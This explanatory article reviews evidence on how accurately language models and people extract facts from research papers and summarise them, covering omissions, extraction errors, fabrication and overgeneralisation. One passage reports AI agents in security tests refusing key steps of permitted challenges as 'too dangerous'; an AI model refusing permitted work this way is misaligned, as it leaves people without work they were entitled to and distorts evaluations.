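# Delegating Document Review and Data Analysis to Language Models: Error Risks, Checking, and the Case for Reading It Yourself

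## What does it mean to hand document review to a language model, and what counts as an error?

Document review means reading a set of documents to select the relevant ones, extract facts from them or summarise them. Researchers have long delegated parts of this work to assistants and students, and many now delegate it to large language models ("models" for short), which generate text in reply to text and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a broader form of this delegation, in which the researcher sets the question and judges the results while models search the literature, process the data and write the drafts.

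Suppose a researcher has 60 papers on treatments for insomnia. She wants a table of results, with one row per paper, and a two-page summary of the findings. Her request involves several jobs. Selection is deciding which papers belong, since the 60 may include a trial plan with no results yet or a paper about teenagers. Extraction is copying specified facts, such as sample size, from a document into a table. Annotation is assigning labels to texts, such as "industry-funded" or "not industry-funded", so that she can count them. If she also wants an average effect across the papers, she needs statistical analysis, which a model does by choosing a method, writing code and running it.

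The two-page summary of 60 papers must leave out almost everything, and two careful people would leave out different things, so it has no single correct answer to check against, as a sample size does. Mistakes also carry over from one job to the next. If the model discards a relevant paper during selection, that paper will also be missing from the table, the average and the summary, and nothing in them will show that it was left out.

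### How a document reaches the model

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the reply it is generating. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". These windows have become large. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens for a model that came out in September 2026.

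Do 60 papers fit? According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the software turns each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text and supplies both to the model. The text alone usually takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. If the papers average 12 pages, that makes 720 pages and somewhere between 1.1 and 2.2 million tokens, before counting the images. So they do not fit, and they also exceed Anthropic's limit of 600 pages per request. (Fitting would not settle the matter anyway, since accuracy tends to fall as the window fills.)

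Software commonly gets round the limit through retrieval, which means storing the text in a search index and fetching the passages that seem to match the question. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how one product does this. Up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text go straight into the context window. If a single document is longer than that, its first 110,000 tokens go in, and the model receives later passages only when a search finds them. If several documents together are too long, the product divides half of the allowance equally among them and the other half in proportion to what remains of each. For 60 papers of equal length, this comes to about 1,800 tokens per paper, or roughly one dense page. Some of the models in the guide run a single search per prompt, and others typically run two or three, which is not many for a table with 60 rows. OpenAI warns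 that these details can change without notice and advises asking for summaries one document at a time.

File type also affects what the model receives. According to the same guide, ChatGPT Enterprise processes spreadsheets with Python code and ignores images embedded in files other than PDFs. If one of the 60 papers is a Word manuscript whose main result appears only in a chart image, the model won't receive that result.

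An agent, by contrast, is a model that uses tools in a loop and decides for itself how to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep a list of file paths, open files when they need them, and run commands that print only the first or last lines of a large file. An agent can therefore work through all 60 papers in turn, even though no single context window could hold them all. It may also divide the work among sub-agents, each of which might use tens of thousands of tokens while exploring and then return a digest of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The model that writes the two-page summary then receives 60 digests, about a twentieth of the original text, and may not read a single page of any paper.

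Readers can't see any of this in the answer. A model generates smooth, complete-looking prose from whatever is in its window, and an abstract and half an introduction are enough for it to produce a plausible row in a table. ChatGPT's acceptance of a file is little evidence that the whole file reached the model, since OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a cap of 2 million tokens per text file, about 18 times what the Enterprise product places directly in the window. Coherence is no better as evidence of a sound reading. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) presents a typology based partly on experts' judgements of answers about scholarly papers, and it includes explanations that are internally consistent but wrong, and likely to look credible to a non-expert.

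OpenAI suggests asking the model to give a section number and the exact source text with every answer, which is worth doing. But the model generates the quotation too, so someone has to check it against the source. Even a genuine quotation shows only that the model received that passage, not that it received the pages around it.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose one of the 60 papers reports a trial of bright-light lamps. All 120 participants were over 65 and had chronic insomnia. Half used a bright lamp and half used a dim one. After four weeks, the bright-lamp group was sleeping 11 minutes a night longer than the dim-lamp group. After eight weeks, when the trial ended, the difference was 24 minutes. Fourteen people dropped out of the bright-lamp group, mostly because of headaches, and three dropped out of the dim-lamp group.

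An omission is something in the source that the output should contain but does not. Here the model leaves out the dropouts. In the table, this might appear as an empty cell, which at least prompts a question, although the researcher cannot tell from it whether the model missed the number or the paper never gave it. In the summary, nothing marks the gap, and the paragraph on lamps reads as if everybody had finished the trial.

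An incorrect extraction is a value or statement that differs from what the source says. The table gives the eight-week result as 11 minutes. That number is in the paper, so a checker who searches the PDF for "11 minutes" will find it and may miss the mistake. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong time point as incorrect data, along with a wrong population, outcome, treatment group or analysis set. With 60 papers, the model can also make an incorrect extraction by attributing a true finding to the wrong paper.

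Fabrication is output with no basis in the source. For example, a summary might state that the benefit persisted at six months when nobody measured anything after week eight.

Overgeneralisation is harder to see, because every word may have some connection to the source. A summary overgeneralises when it states a finding more broadly than the source does. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) distinguishes three ways this happens. A summary can drop the limits on who the finding is about, so that a result for 120 people with chronic insomnia becomes a claim about "older adults". It can change the past tense to the present, so that "slept longer" becomes "sleep longer". Or it can turn a description into advice, such as "doctors should recommend bright-light lamps to older patients". Peters and Chin-Yee compare the summary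 with the source text, not with the truth, so a broader claim would misreport its source even if it were correct.

Researchers do not agree on these categories. Oami and colleagues note that no standard framework exists for classifying extraction errors, and they classify incorrect and fabricated data separately. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, use "hallucinated" to cover wrong values, wrong units and overgeneralised entries. The 11-minute mistake would count as incorrect data in the first study but as a hallucination in the second, so comparing "hallucination rates" between studies means little without checking how each defines the term.

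### Recall, precision and the reference standard

To score a model, or a person, researchers need a set of answers that they treat as correct. This is the reference standard. Suppose that it lists 100 facts from the lamp paper, and that the model's output looks like this:

| | Count or share |
|---|---|
| Facts in the source | 100 |
| Facts the model reports | 90 |
| Reported facts that are right | 88 |
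| Precision (88 of 90) | 98% |
| Recall (88 of 100) | 88% |

Precision is the share of reported items that are correct. Recall, which medical researchers often call sensitivity, is the share of the items the model should have found that it did find. Both measures also apply to selecting papers, where recall is the share of relevant papers that the model kept.

A reader who looks only at the output sees 90 entries, almost all of them right, and may reasonably conclude that the model is about 98% accurate. Suppose she then checks every entry against the paper and fixes both mistakes. She ends up with 90 of the 100 facts if both mistakes were garbled versions of real facts, or 88 if both were fabrications she had to delete. At least ten facts are still missing, and checking the entries could not have revealed them. If all 60 papers went the same way, she would have 5,400 entries to check, 120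 of them wrong, and at least 600 facts would be missing from the table.

Both measures give every fact equal weight, even though a missing count of deaths can reverse a conclusion and a rounding error seldom matters. Oami and colleagues therefore also grade errors as major or minor, according to whether they could affect the review's results.

The reference standard is also made by people and can be wrong. Oami and colleagues took theirs from data that two or more reviewers had extracted by hand, and corrected it against the original publications when the evaluation exposed a mistake. Without those corrections, a model would be marked wrong for finding a fact the reviewers had missed.

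### The case for delegating and the case for reading

Defenders of delegation argue that a model should be compared with a real human assistant, not an ideal reader. An assistant on the 47th paper of the week also skips footnotes and copies from the wrong column. And many collections would never get a careful human reading anyway. Feng and Liu point out that thousands of new preprints appear every week and that no one can read even a fraction of them, so relevant work in neighbouring fields goes unnoticed. People who test AI systems have the same trouble with logs, the records of what a system did during a test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, calls reading every transcript in a large dataset "impractical". A model that gets 88 of the 100 facts in a document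 is an improvement if nobody would otherwise have read it.

A model's speed lets a researcher add questions partway through a review. If she decides in the third month that she also needs to know which participants were taking sleeping pills, a model can go through the papers again that afternoon. A human team would need days and might well drop the question. Feng and Liu add that a professor with no doctoral students, or a researcher whose first language is not English, can now cover a literature that used to require a well-staffed group.

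Part of the case against delegation is the effort of checking, an objection that can hold even when models do the work well. Feng and Liu, who are broadly hopeful about delegation, argue that a checker must reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work before judging it, whereas someone who does the work gains that understanding along the way. Delegation then moves the labour "from production to inspection" without removing it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, similarly argues that efficiency gains for lawyers "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) concludes from this that the net value may be negligible in many legal settings, though it acknowledges that checking takes little work when the stakes are low.

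How widely this argument applies depends on the task. Feng and Liu say that output takes more work to check the more inference it contains. A two-page summary contains a great deal of inference, but a sample size given with its page number contains almost none, and looking it up on that page is quicker than searching the document for it.

Omissions are the harder problem for the defenders. Page numbers make the 90 reported facts faster to check, but they don't help anyone find the ten that are missing. Somebody has to read the paper to find those, and delegating the review of that paper has then saved very little work. The researcher could estimate how much the model misses by reading a sample of the papers in full, but she would still lack the facts it missed in the papers outside the sample.

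Some researchers see reading as part of the research rather than a preliminary to it. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents the position of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They hold that methods such as reflexive thematic analysis inherently require a human researcher, so their objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. In reflexive thematic analysis, researchers develop themes from material such as interviews while examining how their own standpoint shapes the reading. Reading also matters for training, according to *'Friction-maxxing' in school*, an essay on neuroscience teaching in The Transmitter, which argues that students do not learn to identify a paper's main points by outsourcing the task.

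Dubois and colleagues give a more practical reason to read: people often do not know what to ask for until they have looked. In their example, AI agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of security challenges. The team read some of the transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous", so the low scores did not simply reflect a lack of skill. They call this kind of reading "essential" and admit that people are tempted to skip it. UK AISI's shorter version, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, recommends inspecting at least a few transcripts by hand, running an automated scanner over the collection, and checking some of the scanner's results against known correct answers. A researcher with 60 insomnia papers could use this procedure unchanged, but it would not suit the signatories of the open letter, because they consider the interpretation done by the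 scanner to be the analysis itself.

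## How accurately do people and models extract facts from documents?

Defenders of delegation want models compared with real assistants, who make many mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers write systematic reviews. They search for every study on a question, select the relevant ones by fixed rules and extract the results. They often combine these results in a meta-analysis, which produces one average ("pooled") effect. Published reviews list the studies behind their numbers, so other researchers can check them against the originals.

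### How often people get it wrong

When researchers check extracted data, they usually find errors. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites two early examples. Jones and colleagues reproduced 34 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict review methods, and found extraction errors in 20 of them (59%). Gøtzsche and colleagues picked two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses, and in 17 of the meta-analyses (63%) they found errors in the data extracted from at least one of the two trials. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives the Jones figure as 50% rather than 59%, and puts the number of reviews at 42 in its text and 34 in a table. Either the two papers counted different things or someone made an error.

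Xu and colleagues then did a much larger check, tracing the numbers for 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of treatment side effects back to the original sources. They could not reproduce the review's numbers for 1,762 of the trials (17%). These trials appeared in 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews. All three percentages describe the same errors. The percentage is much higher for reviews than for trials because the average review had about 52 trials, and a single error was enough to count the whole review. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per number, per trial or per review.

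About half of the errors were wrong numbers. One meta-analysis listed 482 people with heart failure in a treatment group where the trial had reported 68. The 482 were people who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity, so this was a real number from the wrong row, like the 11 minutes in the lamp example. Another 30% of the errors were numbers that Xu and colleagues could not trace to any source, and some of those may have been right. Excluding them lowers the error rate from 17% to about 12%. In some other cases, the reviewers entered zero for a side effect that the trial had not reported on, which most people would call fabrication if a model did it.

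People also make mistakes when selecting papers for a review. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, studied 25 reviews from one American centre, whose reviewers made 329,332 decisions about which papers to keep. Two people judged each abstract independently. Compared with the final list of included studies, 10.76% of the decisions on abstracts were wrong, and the rate ranged from 6% to 21% across medical fields.

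That figure makes the reviewers look worse than they were. It counts a decision to keep a paper as an error whenever someone later rejected the paper after reading the full text, even if the abstract gave no hint of the problem. About 18% of papers passed the abstract stage and only 5.5% reached the final list, so more than half of the errors must have been decisions to keep a paper, each of which adds a few minutes of reading. Discarding a relevant paper does more damage. If both reviewers did so, the paper dropped out, and Wang and colleagues could not count the error.

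The usual safeguard is to involve a second person. Mathes and colleagues describe a randomised pilot study by Buscemi and colleagues that compared two ways to do this. In "single" extraction, one person extracted the data and another verified it. In "double" extraction, two people worked independently and then compared results. Single extraction is closer to having a human check a model's work. It produced about 22% more errors than double extraction, which took 49 minutes longer on average.

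Double extraction still leaves many errors. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from ten trials of drugs and ten trials of other treatments. The error rates, measured per trial, were 64.65% for the drug trials and 59.90% for the others. After double-checking, they fell to 44.88% and 39.54%, a reduction of only about a third. Students may not be typical, but in another study that Mathes and colleagues summarise, reviewers with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all had error rates of around 25%.

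Such errors usually change the pooled result slightly and leave the conclusion unchanged. Jones and colleagues reported that all the errors they found changed the summary results, but none changed a review's conclusions. In the Buscemi pilot, the two methods gave nearly the same pooled effects. Gøtzsche and colleagues found larger shifts. Correcting the data moved the pooled effect by more than 0.1 standard deviations in seven of ten meta-analyses that contained a faulty trial. When Xu and colleagues reran 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect reversed direction in 10 (3.5%), and statistical significance appeared or disappeared in 19 (6.6%).

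Extraction errors distort results most when outcomes are rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with two deaths in the treatment group and one in an equally large control group. The treatment appears to double the risk of death, but if a reviewer records the two deaths as one, it appears to have no effect on risk.

### A model with a human checker

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one arm, people extracted the data in the traditional way. In the other, Claude extracted the data first and a human reviewer verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which arm an answer came from assessed the results, which covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

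| | Model plus human checker | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Items per study | 148 | 148 |
| Wrong or missing items per study | 13 | 16 |
| Major errors per study | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The last three rows come from simple division. A typical study had about 148 items, of which 13 were wrong with the model and 16 without it. Precision was 99.2%, so at most about one of those 13 errors can be a false entry in the table, and the rest are missing items. Missed items were the most common error in both arms, and in the model's arm the checker had also failed to catch them.

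The two-point difference in accuracy is probably less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals do not overlap (90.4% to 91.6% against 88.3% to 89.6%), but they are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. Items from the same paper probably aren't, since a badly written paper makes errors more likely throughout. The difference in major errors is smaller, and the intervals for those do overlap. It is therefore safer to read the result as "about as accurate, and faster" than as "more accurate".

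The median time saved was 41 minutes per study. The researcher with 60 insomnia papers would save about 41 hours if her papers were similar. Gartlehner and colleagues warn that they had difficulty tracking time consistently.

A person verified every extraction the model made, so 91.0% is the accuracy of a person and a model together. The study doesn't show that a researcher can rely on a model's extractions without checking them. It also used old models (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024. A newer model might well leave the checker less to correct.

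In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner presents a plan for a larger test, which will compare people alone, people with AI tools and AI tools alone in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The organisers will drop a tool if its recall in data extraction is below 90% or if more than 3% of its extractions contain major errors. These limits are based partly on a survey of what users expect from AI. Neither arm of the 2025 study reached 90% recall, and the people working alone fell further short, so users apparently hold AI tools to a higher standard than their colleagues. One of the two tools in the test is Nested Knowledge, and the plan discloses that Gartlehner's employer, RTI International, holds a stake in it. A similar comparison, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), was still at the protocol stage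 in June.

### Models working alone

Without a checker, the main problem is that models leave out too much. Li and colleagues gave three models 58 full reports of clinical trials, taken from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions, and built the answer key by hand. One prompt asked in general terms for the relevant study characteristics and outcomes. Another named the particular outcomes the meta-analysis had used, such as bone density at the hip. The table gives the results for statistical data, which include sample sizes, averages and dropouts.

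| | Precision, general prompt | Recall, general prompt | Precision, outcomes named | Recall, outcomes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 21% | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 45% | 95% | 76% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 39% | 92% | 70% |

With the general prompt, 94% of Grok-3's answers were correct, but it missed more than 60% of the statistical data. Across all models, prompts and types of data, 87.8% of the errors were missing items and 10.3% were wrong values, such as reporting 32 people in a control group of 17.

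Recall was low partly because the request was vague. The answer key contained only the measurements the meta-analysts had used, and the general prompt did not list them. A human assistant with the same instructions would have missed some too. Naming the outcomes raised recall by about 15 percentage points on average across all types of data. Merging the three models' output raised it by 6 points, and asking a model to review its own work raised it by 2. But even the best combination, Gemini with the outcomes named, missed about a quarter of the statistical results.

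The models did better on other material. Recall was 70% to 78% for information about a trial's quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, because papers tend to report this in standard phrases. Recall reached 84% for basic study information. Li and colleagues therefore recommend three levels of automation for different kinds of data.

These were mostly small or inexpensive models from early 2025, and recall has probably risen since. The gap between high precision and low recall is more useful to know about than the recall figures themselves, because anyone can test for it on a few papers with their own model.

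### The Elicit evaluations

Elicit is a commercial research assistant that fills in a table from uploaded papers, which is very close to what the insomnia researcher wants. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tested it on papers from seven of their own reviews in the life and environmental sciences, in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*. For each field in the table, they refined a prompt on eight papers until Elicit got at least seven right, stopping after five rounds if it still hadn't. They found a prompt that met this standard for 70 of 90 fields. When they ran those 70 prompts on eight new papers per review, only 48 met it again. So a prompt that works on the first few papers may well do worse on the rest.

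Accuracy on the new papers was about 87%. This figure is generous because the team had already dropped the 20 fields on which Elicit failed and had avoided the numbers that a meta-analysis needs, which often appear in tables and figures that their subscription could not process. During development, Elicit succeeded on three of the six fields that asked for a single number and 12 of the 13 that asked for names or other free text. The difference could be chance with so few fields, but it is consistent with the weakness on statistical data that Li and colleagues found.

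On the 26 fields that allowed a direct comparison, two human extractors disagreed with each other on 4 of 208 values (1.9%), and Elicit disagreed with the human answers on 22 (10.6%). These extractors did far better than those in the medical studies, probably because most of the fields were simple questions, such as whether a paper had a conflict-of-interest statement. Elicit made some mistakes that would be odd for a person, such as repeatedly treating a mention of ethics approval as proof that the researchers had registered a study protocol.

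Lagisz and colleagues also repeated the extraction from different user accounts, using the same prompts and files. Almost 90% of the values matched, but fewer than half of the supporting quotations did. During the study, the company moved all users to a "high accuracy" mode. When the team reran everything, accuracy was 82.1%, down from 86.6%. The drop is on the edge of statistical significance, so it may not be real. But accuracy did not improve, and anyone who had tuned prompts to the old version would have had to test them again.

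Lagisz and colleagues summarize other evaluations of Elicit, whose results vary. In one, with 20 medical trials, 4% of the values were wrong and another 46% were broadly right but lacked important details. In another, Elicit was right on 91% of 180 values, scoring 100% on study design and participant descriptions and 73% on review-specific fields. In a third, on fisheries management, it performed about as well as people. Elicit advertises 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, but that figure doesn't cover outcomes, which are the data a meta-analysis combines.

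### Newer models and teams of agents

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 extract 21 fields from each of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. Human reviewers had needed about a year for the same work. Each model's run cost less than $10. On average, GPT-4.1 matched the human answers 78% of the time and GPT-5 82%, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

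Results varied widely between questions. GPT-5 matched the human answer on whether a paper was about a specific region in 94% of cases, but on the authors' sub-disciplines in only 37%. It scored 84% on questions with one answer from a fixed list and 66% on questions that required selecting every option that applied. Some of the low scores probably reflect badly defined questions, since it is hard for anyone to decide whether an author counts as an epidemiologist or a public health researcher.

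*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compares a system of several agents with a single prompt to the same model. The agents design the search, write the instructions, screen the papers and extract the data. In tests on 178 epidemiology papers with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, ReviewPilot had a precision of 74% and a recall of 84%, compared with 71% and 84% for the single prompt. Results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash were similar. The gain is small for such a complex system, especially since Xue and colleagues had refined parts of it on the same collection of papers.

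ReviewPilot's clearer advantage was that its answers were easier to trace. With gpt-6-luna, 71% of its answers fully matched the experts' and included a quotation that the software could find in the paper, compared with 53% for the single prompt. Xue and colleagues point out that a quotation can appear in the paper without supporting the answer.

In Xue and colleagues' tests, recall was higher than precision, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. The models erred by reporting more values than the experts had. The tests asked for only five fields, such as the routes by which a disease spreads. A short list of specific questions is much easier to complete than a full table of statistics, so these results don't show that newer models no longer leave things out. Xue and colleagues also ran each test once and used cheap models; ReviewPilot with gpt-6-luna cost a third of a cent per paper.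 More expensive models may do considerably better.

### otto-SR

The strongest results for automation come from otto-SR, a system that screens papers, extracts data and judges study quality. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system's developers compare it with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant papers and the researchers kept 81.7%, while both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. In data extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers were 79.7% accurate.

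The human score in the otto-SR test is surprisingly low, given that people alone reached 89.0% in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. The otto-SR test also covered fewer data points per study, about nine (4,495 from 495 studies) compared with 148. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the choice of people and questions, and accuracy on nine items per paper is weak evidence of accuracy on 148.

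The developers also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, where the original reviewers had found 64. In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Christian Cao, who leads the project, called this "superhuman performance" and said that 12 work-years of reviewing had been done in two days. According to the longer account, two people verified the output that went into the meta-analyses. The headline Cochrane results, like the 91.0% in the earlier study, therefore come from a model whose output people checked.

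Little criticism of otto-SR has been published, mainly because outsiders have had little to examine. A librarian writing in UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* had spoken to the developers and offered suggestions, but could not assess the tool in July 2025 without access to it. According to the page, otto-SR was still unreleased in 2026, and it uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, so the results do not show how the latest models perform. The comparison with people is serious, and the developers had the extraction key adjudicated blind. But they were testing their own product, so somebody else needs to repeat the study.

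### When the answer key is wrong

Almost all of these scores depend on a reference standard, or answer key, that people wrote. Suppose a key has 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong. A model that reads every paper perfectly will score 95%, while one that makes only the same 50 mistakes will score 100%.

Selection has the same problem. If the reviewers overlooked a relevant paper and the model keeps it, the model gets a false inclusion. Wang and colleagues concluded from their screening data that it may be enough for a tool to match human error rates, since nobody reaches zero. (One of them worked for a company that sells screening software.)

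Sometimes an answer key can't be fully right because the source allows more than one answer. Gartlehner and colleagues found that their two arms disagreed on 22.8% of items, but the arms' error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to only 20.0%. So the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers on at least 2.8% of items. Experts also differ on numbers. In a study by Tendal and colleagues, described by Mathes and colleagues, pairs of experienced methodologists extracted data from the same trials. Their estimates of the treatment effect agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations on only 61% of the trials, and pairs of PhD students agreed that closely on 46%.

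The study by Cinar and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has matched people. Its human reviewers worked in pairs and agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, and a third person settled their disagreements. GPT-5 matched the settled answers 82% of the time, which isn't directly comparable with the 74% agreement between reviewers. If the third person always sided with one of the two reviewers, the average reviewer matched the settled answer in the 74% of cases where the pair agreed and in half of the remaining 26%, or 87% overall. By that estimate, GPT-5 did slightly worse than a typical reviewer, but the reviewers had helped to write the answers they were scored against.

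Researchers can correct the answer key while evaluating a model. When Lagisz and colleagues checked the cases where Elicit disagreed with them, they found and fixed eight mistakes of their own, fewer than 1% of the values. This is fairer than leaving the mistakes in, but it can also inflate the model's score. People look for errors only where the model and the key differ, so they fix mistakes that counted against the model and miss wrong answers that the model and the key share.

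Cinar and colleagues suggest comparing the answers of two models. If the models agree with each other but not with the human answer key, the key may be wrong. For the field recording whether a simulation built on an existing one, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other 87% of the time and with the human answers 78% and 80% of the time. This comparison is a reasonable way to choose which answers to recheck, but it can't settle who was right. As Cinar and colleagues acknowledge, the two models may have learned from the same texts, or the software may have garbled the same PDF for both.

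To make a better answer key, people have to go back to the papers and check the agreements as well as the disagreements, ideally without knowing which answers came from the model. This is slow, and it still leaves some errors. Xu and colleagues, who were studying extraction errors, double-checked the data that four of them had extracted and found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%. Many of the differences between people and models in these studies are no larger than that.

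## What do model-written summaries leave out or overstate?

An answer key is even harder to write for a summary than for a table of extracted facts, because leaving out a fact is an error only if the reader needed it. In the lamp trial, the 14 people who dropped out of the bright-lamp group matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to recommend the lamp, but hardly at all to someone counting lamp trials.

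Scorers therefore have to guess what the reader needed and can easily penalise the wrong things. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) tested the summaries that their company's cancer-care app writes for clinicians. An LLM judge, a model that checks or scores another model's output, gave some summaries very low marks for completeness. When the researchers read those summaries themselves, they found that the main fault was that they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

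Standard quality scores can also miss serious errors. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added an unsupported diagnosis, worded as an unconfirmed possibility, to hospital records and had models summarise each patient's stay. Their main model repeated the diagnosis in 25% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16% when it does not. The quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed a small sample, in which seven of the repeated diagnoses really were unsupported. Five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

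Comparing a model's answer with an expert's doesn't reliably show what the model should have included, because experts also choose what to mention. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), a comparison on papers about microbes and cancer, attributes most of the models' omissions to differences in emphasis or level of detail. The models also often included points from the papers that were missing from individual experts' answers.

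### Claims that grow broader

Overstatement is easier to score than omission, because a checker can compare the summary's claim with the source's. Peters and Chin-Yee did this for 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 600 on full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results included a claim about a whole category of people or things, a finding in the present tense, or a recommendation. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written each summary, and mostly agreed with the two coders.

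Scientists make broad claims too. Of the 100 medical abstracts that the models summarised, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table uses these originals as the baseline and shows how many of the models' summaries contained one.

| | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
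| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Models occasionally narrowed a claim, but they broadened claims much more often. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three, which accounts for the rise from 20 to 65.

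The most surprising result is in the second column, where an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested the idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved slightly. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

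They also compared the models' summaries with ones from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise research for other doctors. On 100 medical articles, the human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. By the same measure, LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but the table shows the rate rising from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. The human comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and doctors writing for other doctors are probably more careful than university press officers.

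Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested, produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the baseline, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 and was rated significantly worse than the originals.

### A drug trial with two of its limits missing

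One of the abstracts reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. This summary specifies the patients but omits the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

Suppose a 15-year-old patient hates taking metformin, a common diabetes tablet, and the doctor is considering a permanent switch to dulaglutide. The summary seems to support the switch, but the original finding does not. The researchers compared dulaglutide with a placebo, and some participants were also taking metformin or insulin, so the result is no evidence that dulaglutide can replace metformin. It also doesn't cover anything after six months. A doctor who knew this might add dulaglutide to the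 metformin, or look for a trial that compared the two drugs directly, before stopping a treatment that works.

The summary also omits the finding that dulaglutide had no effect on body mass index. If the doctor hoped the patient would lose weight, this could change the decision too.

### Is a broader claim a mistake?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee count a broader claim as an error whether or not it is a reasonable inference. Dulaglutide, for example, may well be effective and safe for young people in general. He argues that abstracts are compressed and cautious, that scientists routinely generalise much further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation. On this view, the study measures how closely models follow the wording of abstracts and cannot establish how often they mislead readers.

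Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be warranted and are sometimes necessary for communicating with the public. People also overgeneralise when they summarise research. Utrecht University, where Peters works, reported in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure was the rate at which one model, given one prompt, made claims broader than the source.

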